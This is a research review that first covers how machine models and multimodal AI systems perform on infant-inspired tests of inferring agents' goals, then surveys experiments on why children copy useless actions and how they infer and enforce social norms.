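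In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained another transformer on video alone. It scored 74% on preferences but only 21% when the agent really needed the key. It often predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it had learned to associate the fading with the passage of time, because the agent's trip to the key was shorter in training.

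Li and colleagues also added eight tasks about interactions between agents, such as helping and hindering. In two of them, an object moves to another room while the agent that wants it either watches or is away. The transformer was right 97.5% of the time when the agent had seen the move and 2.4% of the time when it had not, which means the transformer nearly always predicted that the agent would go to where the object actually was.

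AGENT, a benchmark from the same year as the original one, tests some of the same abilities. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes it as a large set of 3D animations. Its developers checked it against adults' judgments. AGENT's test episodes differ less from its training episodes than the original benchmark's do, so it is a weaker test of whether a system can combine what it has learned. On AGENT too, a Bayesian planner generalised better than neural networks with little built-in structure.

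### What current models do

These networks were small and were trained on little besides the benchmarks' own animations. Current multimodal models, which process images or video as well as text, are trained on a large part of the internet. Their scores on either benchmark are hard to find, but *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) tested eight of them on a version of Woodward's task. An updated version of the study includes models from around the start of 2026.

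In half of the 200 videos, a person or animal moves to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushes something like a ball towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the model chooses between two pictures of what happens next. A person or animal should follow the object to its new place, while a ball should roll to the same place as before. Two hundred adults each judged one video.

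Accuracy alone is misleading here, because a model that always predicted the same place would do perfectly with balls and fail completely with people. It is more informative to compare how often each model predicted that the actor would follow the object in the two conditions:

| | Person or animal follows the object | Pushed object follows the object |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% |
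| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% |

All four models treated people and animals differently from pushed objects. Claude Opus 4.6 did so despite a strong tendency to predict the same place in both conditions, which explains its low accuracy with people and animals. The other four models, which were older or smaller, made almost no distinction. GPT-4o, for example, predicted that the actor would follow the object in 35% of videos with people or animals and 40% of those with pushed objects.

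The task is less clear-cut than the scores suggest. The actor has chosen only once, and a quarter of the adults gave the "wrong" answer about people and animals. If an observer starts out favoring neither object, as Zhi-Xuan's model does, seeing one choice raises the probability it assigns to the same choice next time only from 1 in 2 to 2 in 3. Still, the difference between the two conditions is too large to be noise, and nobody had trained these models on the task.

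Treger and Ullman argue that machines would learn such tasks better if they first acquired a few infant concepts. They trained two networks, built from the same large pretrained models, on sequences of pictures. Only one network was also given a label for each actor, "animate" or "non-animate". With 320 examples, the network with labels reached perfect accuracy, while the other reached about 80%. This is unsurprising, because the label determined how the actor would move in these pictures.

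A further experiment is more persuasive. Both networks received information about whether the actor could move by itself, but only one learned to classify actors before learning to predict their movements. That network was nearly perfect, while the other reached 85% with the largest training set. The advantage still depended on people choosing the right concept to teach first.

Current models have more difficulty with subtler intentions. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked nine vision-language models to describe animations of two triangles. The models' descriptions were on average close to those of typical adults when one triangle chased or followed the other. But when one coaxed, mocked or deceived the other, every model attributed less intention than adults usually do. The models averaged 2.3 on a scale from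 0 to 5, compared with 4.3 for adults.

The models saw sixteen still frames from each film, though, whereas people watch it move. Language models also graded the descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues did not check those grades against human ones. Some models described intentions better when the frames were numbered in order, so part of the difficulty may have been working out what moved where. The benchmark *BabyVision* (2026) compares models with children aged 3 to 12 on basic visual skills, in response to evidence that models can excel at expert-level questions and still struggle with simple perception. A model's failure on an infant's test may therefore come from misreading the picture rather than misunderstanding the agent.

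### Language models that write the planning model

Much of the work in inverse planning is describing each new situation, and language models can now do some of it. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called LIRAS, in which a multimodal model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a description of a scene and writes the scene's rules as code. The model then lists what the agent might want or believe, and converts each video frame into symbols. A separate Bayesian program infers which goals, beliefs or costs best explain the agent's movements.

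In one set of puzzles, a player collects keys to unlock doors on the way to one of four gems. After watching the first few steps, people estimated how likely the player was to want each gem. In one scene, they thought gem B was the most likely goal when each key opened only one door. When they learned that keys were reusable, they thought gem A was about as likely as gem B, because a key the player was heading for would now open both doors on the way to gem A. LIRAS's estimates changed in the same way.

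Across five versions of the puzzles, LIRAS's estimates correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.79, about as closely as one half of the participants agreed with the other. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model working without a planner, did about as well on four versions but reached only 0.52 on the version with reusable keys. In an older task, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to pick up packages, and the observer estimates how much each package is worth to the astronaut. LIRAS's estimates of the packages' worth correlated with people's at 0.87 and o3's at 0.33, although o3 was slightly better at estimating how hard each terrain was to cross.

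Ying and colleagues also removed the Bayesian program and had Gemini answer from the code it had written. The correlations between its answers and human judgments dropped sharply, in some cases to around zero. At least for this lightweight model, describing the situation in code was not enough without a separate program to do the inference. o3's results on the puzzles suggest that a stronger model might not need one.

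People still supply much of what LIRAS needs. They built in the assumption that agents act efficiently and keep their beliefs consistent with what they see. They also provided a worked example of the code, the size of the grid and a list of the agent's available actions. The system reads a picture one grid square at a time, so it can't yet handle a picture of an ordinary kitchen.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) presents a different kind of hybrid, in which researchers fixed the model's structure and used a language model to fill in the details of each situation. The model weighs the value of a goal against physical effort and drawbacks that depend on the relationship between the people involved.

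*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) replaces the planner with a language model. A robot builds something together with a person whose target it can't see. The language model generates likely actions for each target the person might have in mind, and the robot raises the probability of the targets that fit what the person has done. Programmers don't have to specify what an efficient builder would do, but the accuracy of the robot's guesses depends on how well the language model predicts people's behavior.

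Machines can now infer simple goals with or without a built-in planner. The best general-purpose models do so after training on far more text and images than any child encounters. We can't tell from their answers whether they compare possible plans or have only learned that people tend to go back to things they chose before. Systems with a built-in planner explicitly compare plans, and in the 2025 tests they usually matched human judgments more closely than models without one. But people still have to build in the assumption that agents act efficiently, and often have to specify which goals to consider.

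## Why children copy actions that serve no purpose

Many customs don't fit the assumption that people act efficiently, so a newcomer who copied only the useful actions would miss them. From about the age of three, children in experiments often copy steps that visibly do nothing, even when they are alone, and some object when a puppet leaves those steps out. Psychologists have proposed that children copy these steps because they mistakenly think the steps help cause the result, because they want to get on with people, or because they are learning a convention. The convention explanation best fits children's objections to the puppet, but all three seem to contribute to the copying.

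### What counts as overimitation

Overimitation is copying steps that are visibly unnecessary for the outcome. *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, excludes cases in which the observer can't see that a step does nothing. For example, someone who copies every key press on an unfamiliar machine is learning how to work it, and may be wise to copy them all.

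Three other kinds of copying are easy to confuse with it:

- Rational imitation, as in the lamp experiments, involves an unusual action that works. A forehead does light the lamp. In overimitation, the copied step is an extra one that contributes nothing.
- Emulation means reproducing a result without copying how the other person achieved it. A visitor who sees the host push the door open with a hip, and then opens it by hand, is emulating.
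- Mimicry is the unconscious copying of another person's mannerisms, usually in conversation. The person copying need not be trying to achieve anything.

### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005) started this research with an experiment reported in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They built a box with two holes. A door covered the front hole, which led to a tube containing a reward. A bolt covered the top hole, which led nowhere because a barrier inside blocked anything pushed through it. The demonstrator knocked on the bolt, removed it and poked a rod into the top hole. She then opened the door and used the same rod to pull out the reward.

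The box came in an opaque version and a clear one, which let an observer see the rod hit the barrier. Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and sixteen Scottish nursery children aged three and four used both versions, in different orders. The researchers calculated the share of each participant's rod insertions that went into the useless top hole rather than the other one. The table gives the medians.

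| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see what it did and dropped it when they could. Those that began with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque one. Seeing inside the box made no detectable difference to whether the children copied the step.

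In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment, she therefore told the children they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and then left the room. They still copied her. This makes it unlikely that they were only performing for her, although a child who thinks the game is about copying may keep playing it alone. The comparison between species is also uneven, because both the children and the chimpanzees watched a human.

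### Three explanations and what they predict

The first explanation is that children believe the useless step helps. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children automatically treat whatever an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object as part of how the object works. This is usually a good way to learn about tools whose workings are hidden, but it misleads them when the adult does something pointless.

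Over and Carpenter (2013), in *The Social Side of Imitation*, base their explanation on children's need to belong. A child who only wants to learn a skill will copy selectively, but one who wants to be like the demonstrator, or feels pressure to fit in, will copy everything. By copying faithfully, the child shows the other person that they are alike.

Ben Kenward and colleagues proposed the third explanation in 2011, which is that children take the useless step to be part of how the activity ought to be done. They may know that it has no effect on the box, just as footballers know that carrying the ball would be an easier way to get it to the goal.

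A child who taps a box before opening it could be doing so for any of these reasons. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate*, therefore looked for situations in which the explanations predict different behavior:

| | Mistaken causal belief | Wish to affiliate | Inferred convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the child taps | Tapping helps to open the box | The child wants to be like the demonstrator | Tapping is part of doing this properly |
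| After the box opens without a tap | The child should stop tapping | The child may continue | The child may continue |
| When a puppet gets the reward without tapping | No reason to protest | No reason to protest | Protest, if the puppet was supposed to be doing the same activity |
| What should reduce copying | Proof that tapping does nothing | Nobody to affiliate with | A task that calls only for the result |

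### The case for a causal mistake

If children believe the useless step is necessary, they should find it hard to leave out even when they try. Lyons and colleagues tested this with 63 children aged three to five. They first trained the children to spot pointless actions. For example, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid and taking out a toy dinosaur, and praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. The children then watched the experimenter get a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, again with a useless step. He told them they could get it out however they wanted, and left.

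The training seems to have done little to stop children from copying. Depending on the object, children who had seen the demonstration had 5 to 147 times higher odds of using the useless mechanism than children who had not. Children who had done best in training were as likely to copy as the other children.

The experimenter then announced that the study was over. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not fall reliably on two of the three objects. On the third, the unnecessary actions remained about four times as common as among children who had seen no demonstration. In another experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them not to copy it. They copied about as often as the first group had, but with so few children, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

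These results show that the copying is persistent, but its cause is less clear. A child who thinks the step belongs to the activity may not count it as silly, because the adult did it on purpose. Lyons and colleagues' best evidence that children believe the useless step has a causal role comes from an object in two halves, with the useless step performed on one half and the useful step on the other. Children copied the useless step much more often when a connector joined the halves than when a gap separated them. Even infants expect objects to need contact to affect each other, so the gap should keep children from believing that the useless step has an effect on the other half. The gap should make no difference to a child who is copying to be sociable.

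Keupp and colleagues' 2013 experiment contradicts this finding. Its useless steps also involved separate objects, yet every child copied at least one of them. Unlike Lyons and colleagues, Keupp and colleagues had not trained the children to spot silly actions, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. Copying was still common in a later experiment from the same laboratory that included such training and used separate objects in half of its tasks.

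### When a puppet leaves out the step

Keupp and colleagues tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds with three games. In one, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. She told half of the children beforehand that she was going to ring the bell. For the others, she first rang the bell, then said she would show them something else, called "daxing", and performed the whole sequence. This introduction drew attention to the method rather than the result.

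Each child took a turn. A puppet then played twice, once with the useless step and once without it, and the bell rang both times. Afterward, the child took another turn.

Copying was very common under both introductions. All but one of the children still copied at least once on their second turns, after they had seen that the step was unnecessary, but the overall rate fell between the two turns. Some of the early copying may have come from a mistaken belief that the step was needed, which the puppet's success corrected, although children may also have concluded that the step was optional.

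The children clearly protested in 29% of the trials in which the puppet left out the useless step, and about half of them did so at least once. They almost never protested when it performed the step. Most of the clear protests used normative language, such as telling the puppet that it "must" do it like this. Protest was more common after the introduction that stressed the method. This was also true of protests made after the bell had rung, when the children could see that the puppet's way worked.

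The experimenter also asked whether the puppet had played correctly. Five-year-olds called the omission wrong and the full sequence right more often than chance, whichever introduction they had heard. Three-year-olds did no better than chance, perhaps because the question was too hard for them.

The protests are good evidence against both rival explanations. A child who taps to be like the demonstrator has no obvious reason to make a puppet tap. But half of the children never protested, and the procedure encouraged children to correct the puppet. It had made deliberate mistakes in a warm-up game, and the experimenter repeatedly asked whether it had done things properly. Some children might also have been objecting to the puppet's use of the word "dax", since it said it would dax and then did something else. This can't explain the protests of children who had only heard about ringing the bell,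 but those children protested less often.

In *Over-imitation is not automatic*, Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) kept the demonstration the same but varied the request. The experimenter showed 32 children aged three to five how to "dax", which meant performing a useless action, then opening a transparent cup and using the puzzle piece inside. She then asked the child either to dax or just to find a piece for the puzzle. Across four such tasks, children copied the useless action in 74% of trials when she asked for the named activity and in 29% when she asked only for the result. Some of the exceptions also support the convention explanation, since in 6 of the 17 cases in which children added the useless step unasked, they explained that they were daxing.

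In a second experiment with 30 children, a puppet announced either that it would "dax" or that it would only collect a puzzle piece, then left out the useless step. Seven of the 15 children who heard it say it would dax protested at least once, compared with two of the 15 who heard it say it would only collect the piece.

The causal explanation fits these results very poorly. If the demonstration had convinced children that the useless action was needed to get the piece, they should have performed it whenever they wanted the piece. The affiliation explanation fits better, as Keupp and colleagues acknowledge, because a child who wants to please the experimenter will do whatever she seems to be asking for.

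In the second experiment, the children who copied most were no more likely to protest than the others. This fits poorly with the convention explanation, because if a single belief about the right way to dax produced both behaviors, children who copied more should also tend to protest more. Fifteen children per group are too few to rule out a link, but many children may copy for one reason and protest for another.

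### Cost, company and disagreement

If children choose to overimitate, they should do it less often when it has worse consequences. Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, showed preschoolers a sequence of actions in which the useless step sometimes destroyed a valuable item that belonged to someone else. The children copied the step significantly less often when it was destructive than when it was harmless. They copied the destructive step more often if the experimenter had presented the sequence as a conventional activity rather than as a way to get a result. They also criticized a third party less for skipping the step when it would have caused damage.

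The effect of the damage doesn't by itself refute the causal explanation, because a child could believe that a step was necessary and still think the result wasn't worth the damage. But such a child would have no reason to care how the experimenter had introduced the activity. The children seem to have weighed a convention against the harm of following it, and the convention still influenced them somewhat.

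Children are more willing to copy an action when they lose something themselves than when it breaks another person's property. In an experiment by Zhao (2023), some children copied the actions needed to build a tower even though they lost marshmallows by doing so. The difference may arise because breaking someone else's property violates a norm that children already know, whereas giving up a treat does not.

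Children also copy useless steps more often when the person who demonstrated them is present, according to a finding cited by Over and Carpenter. In an earlier study of their own, children copied an adult more faithfully after watching videos in which a group of shapes excluded another shape. In another study they describe, four-year-olds went along with a majority's wrong answer in about 40% of trials when they answered in public, and almost never when they answered in private.

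People also copy useless actions without an audience. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), visitors to a zoo saw a stranger, apparently another visitor, take some useless steps while getting a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The stranger did this once, taught nobody and walked away. Most of the children and adults who then tried the box copied the useless steps, without knowing that they were in an experiment. They had little reason to want to be like someone they would never see again. It's hard to say whether they thought the steps were a rule or suspected that they were needed to get the reward.

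Children copy less readily when people disagree. Evans et al. (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless step in front of four- to six-year-olds. The children tended to copy the majority when most demonstrators skipped the step, but not when most performed it, so they weren't simply following the crowd. This result is also a mild problem for the convention explanation, since a step that most people perform should look more like a convention than one that a single adult performs. Perhaps the children concluded that the step was optional once they saw anyone skip it.

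### One action at several levels

One-year-olds often skip pointless steps when they imitate someone, but older children copy those steps even though they understand more about causes. Keupp and two colleagues have argued that both age groups use the same ability to see an action at several levels of a hierarchy of goals.

When the host taps the frame and opens the door, an observer can describe the scene as someone moving a hand, getting into the house or coming home in the family's usual way. Opening the door is a means of getting in, and any other way of opening it would do. Tapping is part of coming home in the family's way, much as using one's feet is part of football, so someone who skips the tap gets in but hasn't come home in that way. An observer can keep several descriptions in mind and choose the one that suits the situation. For example, someone sent to fetch an umbrella only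 needs to get in and can skip the tap, but a guest who wants to arrive as the family does must include it.

If this is right, "overimitation" is a misleading name, because children copy exactly as much as the activity requires under their chosen description of it. This would explain why the same child copies when asked to dax and not when asked for a puzzle piece. But the proposal could be made to fit any result after the fact, since whatever a child does will match some level of the hierarchy. It becomes testable when researchers predict which level a particular instruction or setting will favor, as they did in the 2015 experiments. It is less able to explain why children so often choose the conventional level when nobody has given them a reason to.

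### Other species, cultures and ages

Later studies of apes agree with Horner and Whiten's. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that in these studies chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop any step they identify as irrelevant. Apes can therefore do the causal reasoning that would make copying unnecessary, but they seem to lack a reason to copy anyway.

Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, examined whether the way observers interpret a demonstrator explains why they copy actions that serve no purpose. They showed 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys two actions followed by a reward. They varied how plausible it was that the actions caused the reward and whether the demonstrator seemed to be acting intentionally or teaching. They then compared both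 species' behavior with Bayesian models that made different assumptions about objects and people.

A made-up example shows how such reasoning can lead a child to copy without being confused. Suppose a child thinks there is a 20% chance that tapping helps to open an opaque box. The child also believes that a teacher who knows the box will certainly tap if tapping helps, and has a 10% chance of tapping if it doesn't. After seeing the teacher tap, the child should raise the estimate to 71%. If the box is clear and tapping looks nearly pointless, with a starting chance of 2%, the same demonstration raises it only to 17%. If the child instead sees a stranger fiddling with the box, who is equally likely to tap whether or not tapping helps, the child has no reason to change the estimate.

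Buchsbaum and colleagues found that causal plausibility and the demonstrator's cues affected copying in both children and chimpanzees, though perhaps only children interpreted the cues as teaching. This supports a more flexible version of the causal explanation, in which children infer that a step may matter because a knowledgeable person included it. But this explanation is incomplete, because it implies that children should copy less with a clear box than with an opaque one, and the children in Horner and Whiten's study did not.

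Researchers have observed overimitation in different cultures, and *I wanna be like you* (Dragon and Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes the differences in its frequency as slight. Whether the demonstrator stays in the room also affects copying across cultural groups, which suggests that social motives are not unique to Western children. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) reports that, across cultures, boys copied useless steps more than girls did, which none of the three explanations obviously predicts.

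Dragon and Poulin-Dubois studied 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months. The infants watched an experimenter open three boxes, each with two useful actions and a useless one, such as tapping the lid. They copied 89% of the useful actions and only 16% of the useless ones. About 41% of the infants copied a useless action at least once. Other researchers have found similarly low rates in two-year-olds. Copying useless actions thus becomes more common as children get better at understanding how things work. If it came only from ignorance about causes, one would expect it to become less common. Lyons and colleagues did predict an increase, arguing that children come to rely more on adults when learning about objects.

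To test the affiliation explanation, the researchers also showed the infants a woman and a robot offering identical toys. They assumed that infants who preferred the woman's toys were more strongly drawn to other humans and so would be more likely to overimitate, but they found no such link. However, the infants as a group chose the woman's toy only 51% of the time, and on average they chose any toy in only about two of the four trials. A measure on which infants show no preference is a poor indicator of how strongly they want to affiliate, so the study provides little evidence for or against that explanation.

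### Why many researchers accept several causes

Some experiments have found causal and social influences in the same children. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'*, Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues gave four- to seven-year-olds either an opaque or a transparent box. Copying could increase when the box was opaque and when the children knew that someone had taught the demonstrator how to use it.

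*Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) found that children copied more when the demonstrator used the same tool for the useless step and the useful one, and when the children had previously failed at a task. Children may think everything done with a tool is useful if the tool later gets the reward out. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator used one rod for both holes, which may have increased copying in the original experiment.

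The reasons may also take effect at different times. In the 2021 dual-process study, children copied friendly and unfriendly demonstrators equally at first. Once they knew more than one way to do the task, they preferred the friendly demonstrator's way. A child who knows only one method may copy it to succeed, and start to care whose method it is once there is a choice.

Hoehl and colleagues conclude from their review that overimitation depends on the task and the setting, and that causal reasoning, social motives and the inference of conventions all contribute to it. They also suspect that it is more common in laboratory studies than in everyday life, because the objects are new and interesting, the atmosphere is playful, nothing bad happens to children who waste time, and copying everything is an easy way for them to show they have been paying attention.

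The automatic version of the causal explanation has the least support, because children who see the same demonstration copy much less when someone asks them only for the result. A weaker version, in which children give a knowledgeable adult the benefit of the doubt, is still plausible. Affiliation explains why exclusion and company affect copying, but it explains protest only if children also think that everyone else ought to be like the demonstrator, which is hard to distinguish from believing in a norm. The best evidence that children infer a norm is therefore their protest after the puppet has already succeeded, though only some children protest at that point.

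## How a child gets from one action to a rule

After watching an adult do something once with unfamiliar objects, three-year-olds often correct a puppet that does it differently. They are much more likely to correct it if the adult seemed to know what to do with the objects. Whether the adult was teaching them makes little difference at first. How a child interprets an adult's intention therefore seems to affect whether the child sees a rule. It is harder to show that a child who corrects a puppet has a sense of "ought", and harder still with infants.

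### The same act inside and outside a game

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, designed the experiment that many later studies of protest follow. An adult showed two- and three-year-olds a game called "daxing", which meant pushing a block across a board into a gutter with a small bat. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A puppet then said it was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control tasks, the adult presented both methods as equally acceptable and named neither, and the puppet said only that it was going to show the child something.

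When tipping was a mistake, the three-year-olds often told Max, the puppet, that this was not how the game went. They rarely said this in the control tasks. The two-year-olds also objected more when tipping was a mistake, but mostly with commands, such as telling Max to take the stick. A command is weaker evidence that the child sees a norm, because the child may just want to see a favorite action again. But Max did the same thing in both kinds of task, so a general dislike of tipping can't explain the difference.

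In the control tasks, however, the children had not learned any rule, so in a second experiment the researchers taught 24 three-year-olds a game in every task. In one game, players threw a two-colored block like a die and could put another block through a hole in a wall only if the blue side came up. Max then said either that it would dax too or that it would rather build, and used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested much more when Max had claimed to be playing. They seem to have understood that the rules apply only to players.

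Protest is partly a measure of boldness. In the first experiment, children who had spoken up when Max forgot a necessary tool during a warm-up also protested more in the games.

The adults in these experiments named the games, explained them and pointed out mistakes. The results show that three-year-olds enforce rules they have been given, but not how a child notices a rule that nobody has mentioned.

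### Knowing what to do

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested this without the names and explanations. Each of the 64 three-year-olds saw an adult use four sets of odd objects, performing one action with each set.

For half of the children, the adult seemed to recognize the objects. He took them straight out of a box beside him and gave a long, rising hum with each step. For the others, he seemed to be inventing the action. He acted as if the box was new to him, said "Huh, what's that?", and shrugged after each step. He performed the action equally smoothly in both cases.

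The researchers also varied the ostensive cues. In one condition, the adult sat at the child's table, used the child's name and made eye contact three times. In the other, the adult was a stranger at a separate table who talked to himself and never looked at anyone.

The child was then given the objects and told, "Now, you can have that". The researchers avoided even saying "It's your turn", because that might have suggested a game. Finally, Max did something different with the objects. The table shows how many children in each group of 16 clearly protested at least once.

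| | Adult addressed the child | Adult ignored the child |
|---|---|---|
| Adult seemed to recognize the objects | 15 | 14 |
| Adult seemed to invent the action | 9 | 8 |

On average, the children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to recognize the objects and in 1.13 when he seemed to be making up the action. Whether he had addressed the children made no difference.

An adult who picks up strange objects and starts at once has probably done this before, so the child can take the action as an example of what people do with such objects. An adult who hesitates may just be experimenting. Similarly, a visitor could infer that a host who taps the doorframe in passing, without looking, has probably done it before, but would have less reason to think so if the host stopped and patted it curiously.

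But a person can be just as practised at a private habit, so a child who protests has inferred more than the evidence requires. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the adult's familiarity could have come from his own past experience, and they did not test whether the children thought other people acted the same way.

The children's own copying does not fully explain their protests. They copied the adult more often when he seemed to know what he was doing, so they might have objected only because Max acted differently from them. But among trials in which the child had copied the whole action, children protested 70% of the time when the adult had recognized the objects and 42% when he had been inventing.

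Copying the action may still have been necessary for a child to infer a norm. Children protested against Max in only one of the 20 trials in which they did not copy the action at all. The researchers say that children saw a norm whether or not they had imitated the adult, but these trials give little support for that. The trials came from only 11 children, though, and some of them may just have been shy or bored.

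The experiment has two other limits. The total for protest includes statements about what Max must do, but also commands and pointing at or handing over an object that Max had left out. And when the adult recognized the objects, he seemed to own them, acted as if he had a plan and raised his index finger three times, so we don't know which of these signals the children relied on.

### Does the child need a teacher?

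The lack of an effect from eye contact and names is a problem for natural pedagogy, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory that humans have a specialized ability to learn from people who communicate with them. In their account, ostensive cues such as eye contact and the child's name lead a child to take what follows as general knowledge, such as what a kind of object is for, instead of as a fact about one person on one occasion. Király and colleagues drew on this idea to explain why infants did not copy the head touch selectively when the demonstrator ignored them. If children also use these cues to identify rules, the adult who called them by name should have prompted more protest than the stranger did.

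Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) review the evidence for the theory in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*. Even infants tend to treat what an adult shows them as true of a whole kind of object, and sometimes as widely shared knowledge. In other experiments, preschoolers saw an adult make a new object do something, then received identical objects that didn't work. Most children expected these to work too, whether or not the adult had addressed them while doing it, but those the adult had addressed kept trying for longer.

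The 2011 experiment could not have shown such a difference in persistence, because only one puppet did things differently. So Butler and colleagues had five puppets in turn act differently from what an adult had shown 48 three-year-olds. Children protested against the first puppet to a similar degree whether the adult had taught them or ignored them. With the second puppet, children who had been taught used normative language in an average of 0.42 of the two tasks, compared with 0.13 for the others. Commands and gestures were equally common in both groups, and from the third puppet on there was no reliable difference.

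The result is more credible because the researchers had predicted a difference at the second puppet, but the effect and the sample were small, and the finding needs repeating. It would make sense for children to guess at a rule and soon drop it if nobody else follows it, since a brief wrong guess does them little harm but insisting on it may annoy other children.

A defender of natural pedagogy could also object that the stranger in the 2011 study did give teaching signals. Schmidt and colleagues reply that he gave none of the main signals the theory specifies, such as eye contact. But he raised a finger, which adults often do when explaining something, so the objection has some force. The theory is also largely about infants, and three-year-olds have had more time to learn other ways of spotting a custom. The results are evidence against the claim that children need teaching signals to learn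 general rules, but they are compatible with the claim that being taught makes a lesson last longer.

Children can hold a normative expectation and still stop objecting after a puppet or two. Such an expectation is supposed to survive a breach, but anyone who believes in a rule also believes that other people accept it, and a series of puppets breaking it is evidence that they don't. A visitor who sees one guest walk in without tapping may think the guest rude, but after seeing five do so should doubt that there is a rule. The children may also have grown tired of correcting puppets.

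### One action and no hints

Even when the adult seemed to be inventing the action, children in the 2011 study protested in roughly a quarter of the trials. The researchers suggested that young children might be "promiscuous normativists", who assume by default that norms govern what adults do. Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler and two colleagues pursued this idea in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016). They found that three-year-olds inferred and enforced norms even when nothing in an adult's words or manner suggested one. The children saw the action once, and it stood out only because the adult did it on purpose.

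This suggests that the inference is very easy to trigger, at least in a laboratory. Watching an adult handle strange objects and then a puppet handle them differently encourages children to compare the two. The 2011 team suspected that its warm-up games, in which the puppet Max made mistakes, had made the children more critical of him.

Other cues can also matter, despite the 2016 result. In the earlier study, children protested more than twice as much when the adult had seemed to know the objects as when the adult hadn't. Children see adults perform many deliberate actions every day and can't be treating all of them as rules, but how they choose among them is largely unknown.

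### What else protest could mean

Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) take third-party protest as evidence that young children understand norms as binding on everyone. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) reply that children could make the same protests without understanding a norm.

They suspect, among other things, that children react when someone says one thing and does another. In the original daxing game, Max says that it will dax and then does something else. To separate this from rule-breaking, they acted out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. A figure said it was going to cross the road. When it crossed at a red light, only five children (14%) said anything, although nearly all the children knew the rule. When the light was green but the figure walked across a yard instead, 15 (41%) spoke up, and six of them used words such as "wrong"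 or "have to".

The story format does not explain the children's silence, because about half of another group protested in normative terms when the researchers acted out the daxing game with miniature figures. The result is a serious reason for caution about any experiment in which the puppet announces what it is about to do. It also shows that counting protests can greatly underestimate children's knowledge of rules, since most of the children said nothing when they watched someone break a rule they knew.

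But the mismatch cannot explain the 2011 results, because Max announced only that it now had the objects. It also cannot explain the results of *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009), which used two places instead of an announcement. In one place, familiar objects had their usual use, and in the other they had a special function in a game. Three-year-olds treated the usual action as a mistake only where the game was played.

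In *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* (2014), Brinck raises another objection, arguing that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so these studies reveal little about how children come to understand norms. Someone who says "that's not daxing" may only be explaining what the word means, as one might say that a whale is not a fish. This is a fair point about the named games, but in the 2011 experiment nobody named the actions, so the children had no word to correct.

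Children might also object because they like the first action better. If that were the only reason, they should have objected to Max equally whether the adult had recognized the objects or invented the action. This argument isn't conclusive, because a confident adult could make an action more attractive. The experiment with two places is more convincing because children responded differently to the same action depending on where Max performed it.

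Children may be defending the adult's authority or trying to please them. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing study, many children first looked at the experimenter and intervened only after the experimenter ignored them. But in half of the 2011 sessions, the adult who had performed the action was a stranger who had asked nothing of the children, and the adult in charge was pretending to write.

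In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* (Wolf, Iva and colleagues, 2026), children made up their own way of playing with a toy. The 128 five-year-olds corrected a newcomer about equally often whether they had devised the method and played alone or had done both with puppet partners. The 64 three-year-olds also protested, but less often. Calling the activity a game with rules made no apparent difference.

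These children had no adult rule to defend, although an adult had asked them to come up with a method. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the explanation that children are only defending adults' rules. But it gives some support to another rival explanation, that children just want others to do things their way, because a child who invents a method alone and then imposes it on a stranger has not learned a shared standard from anyone.

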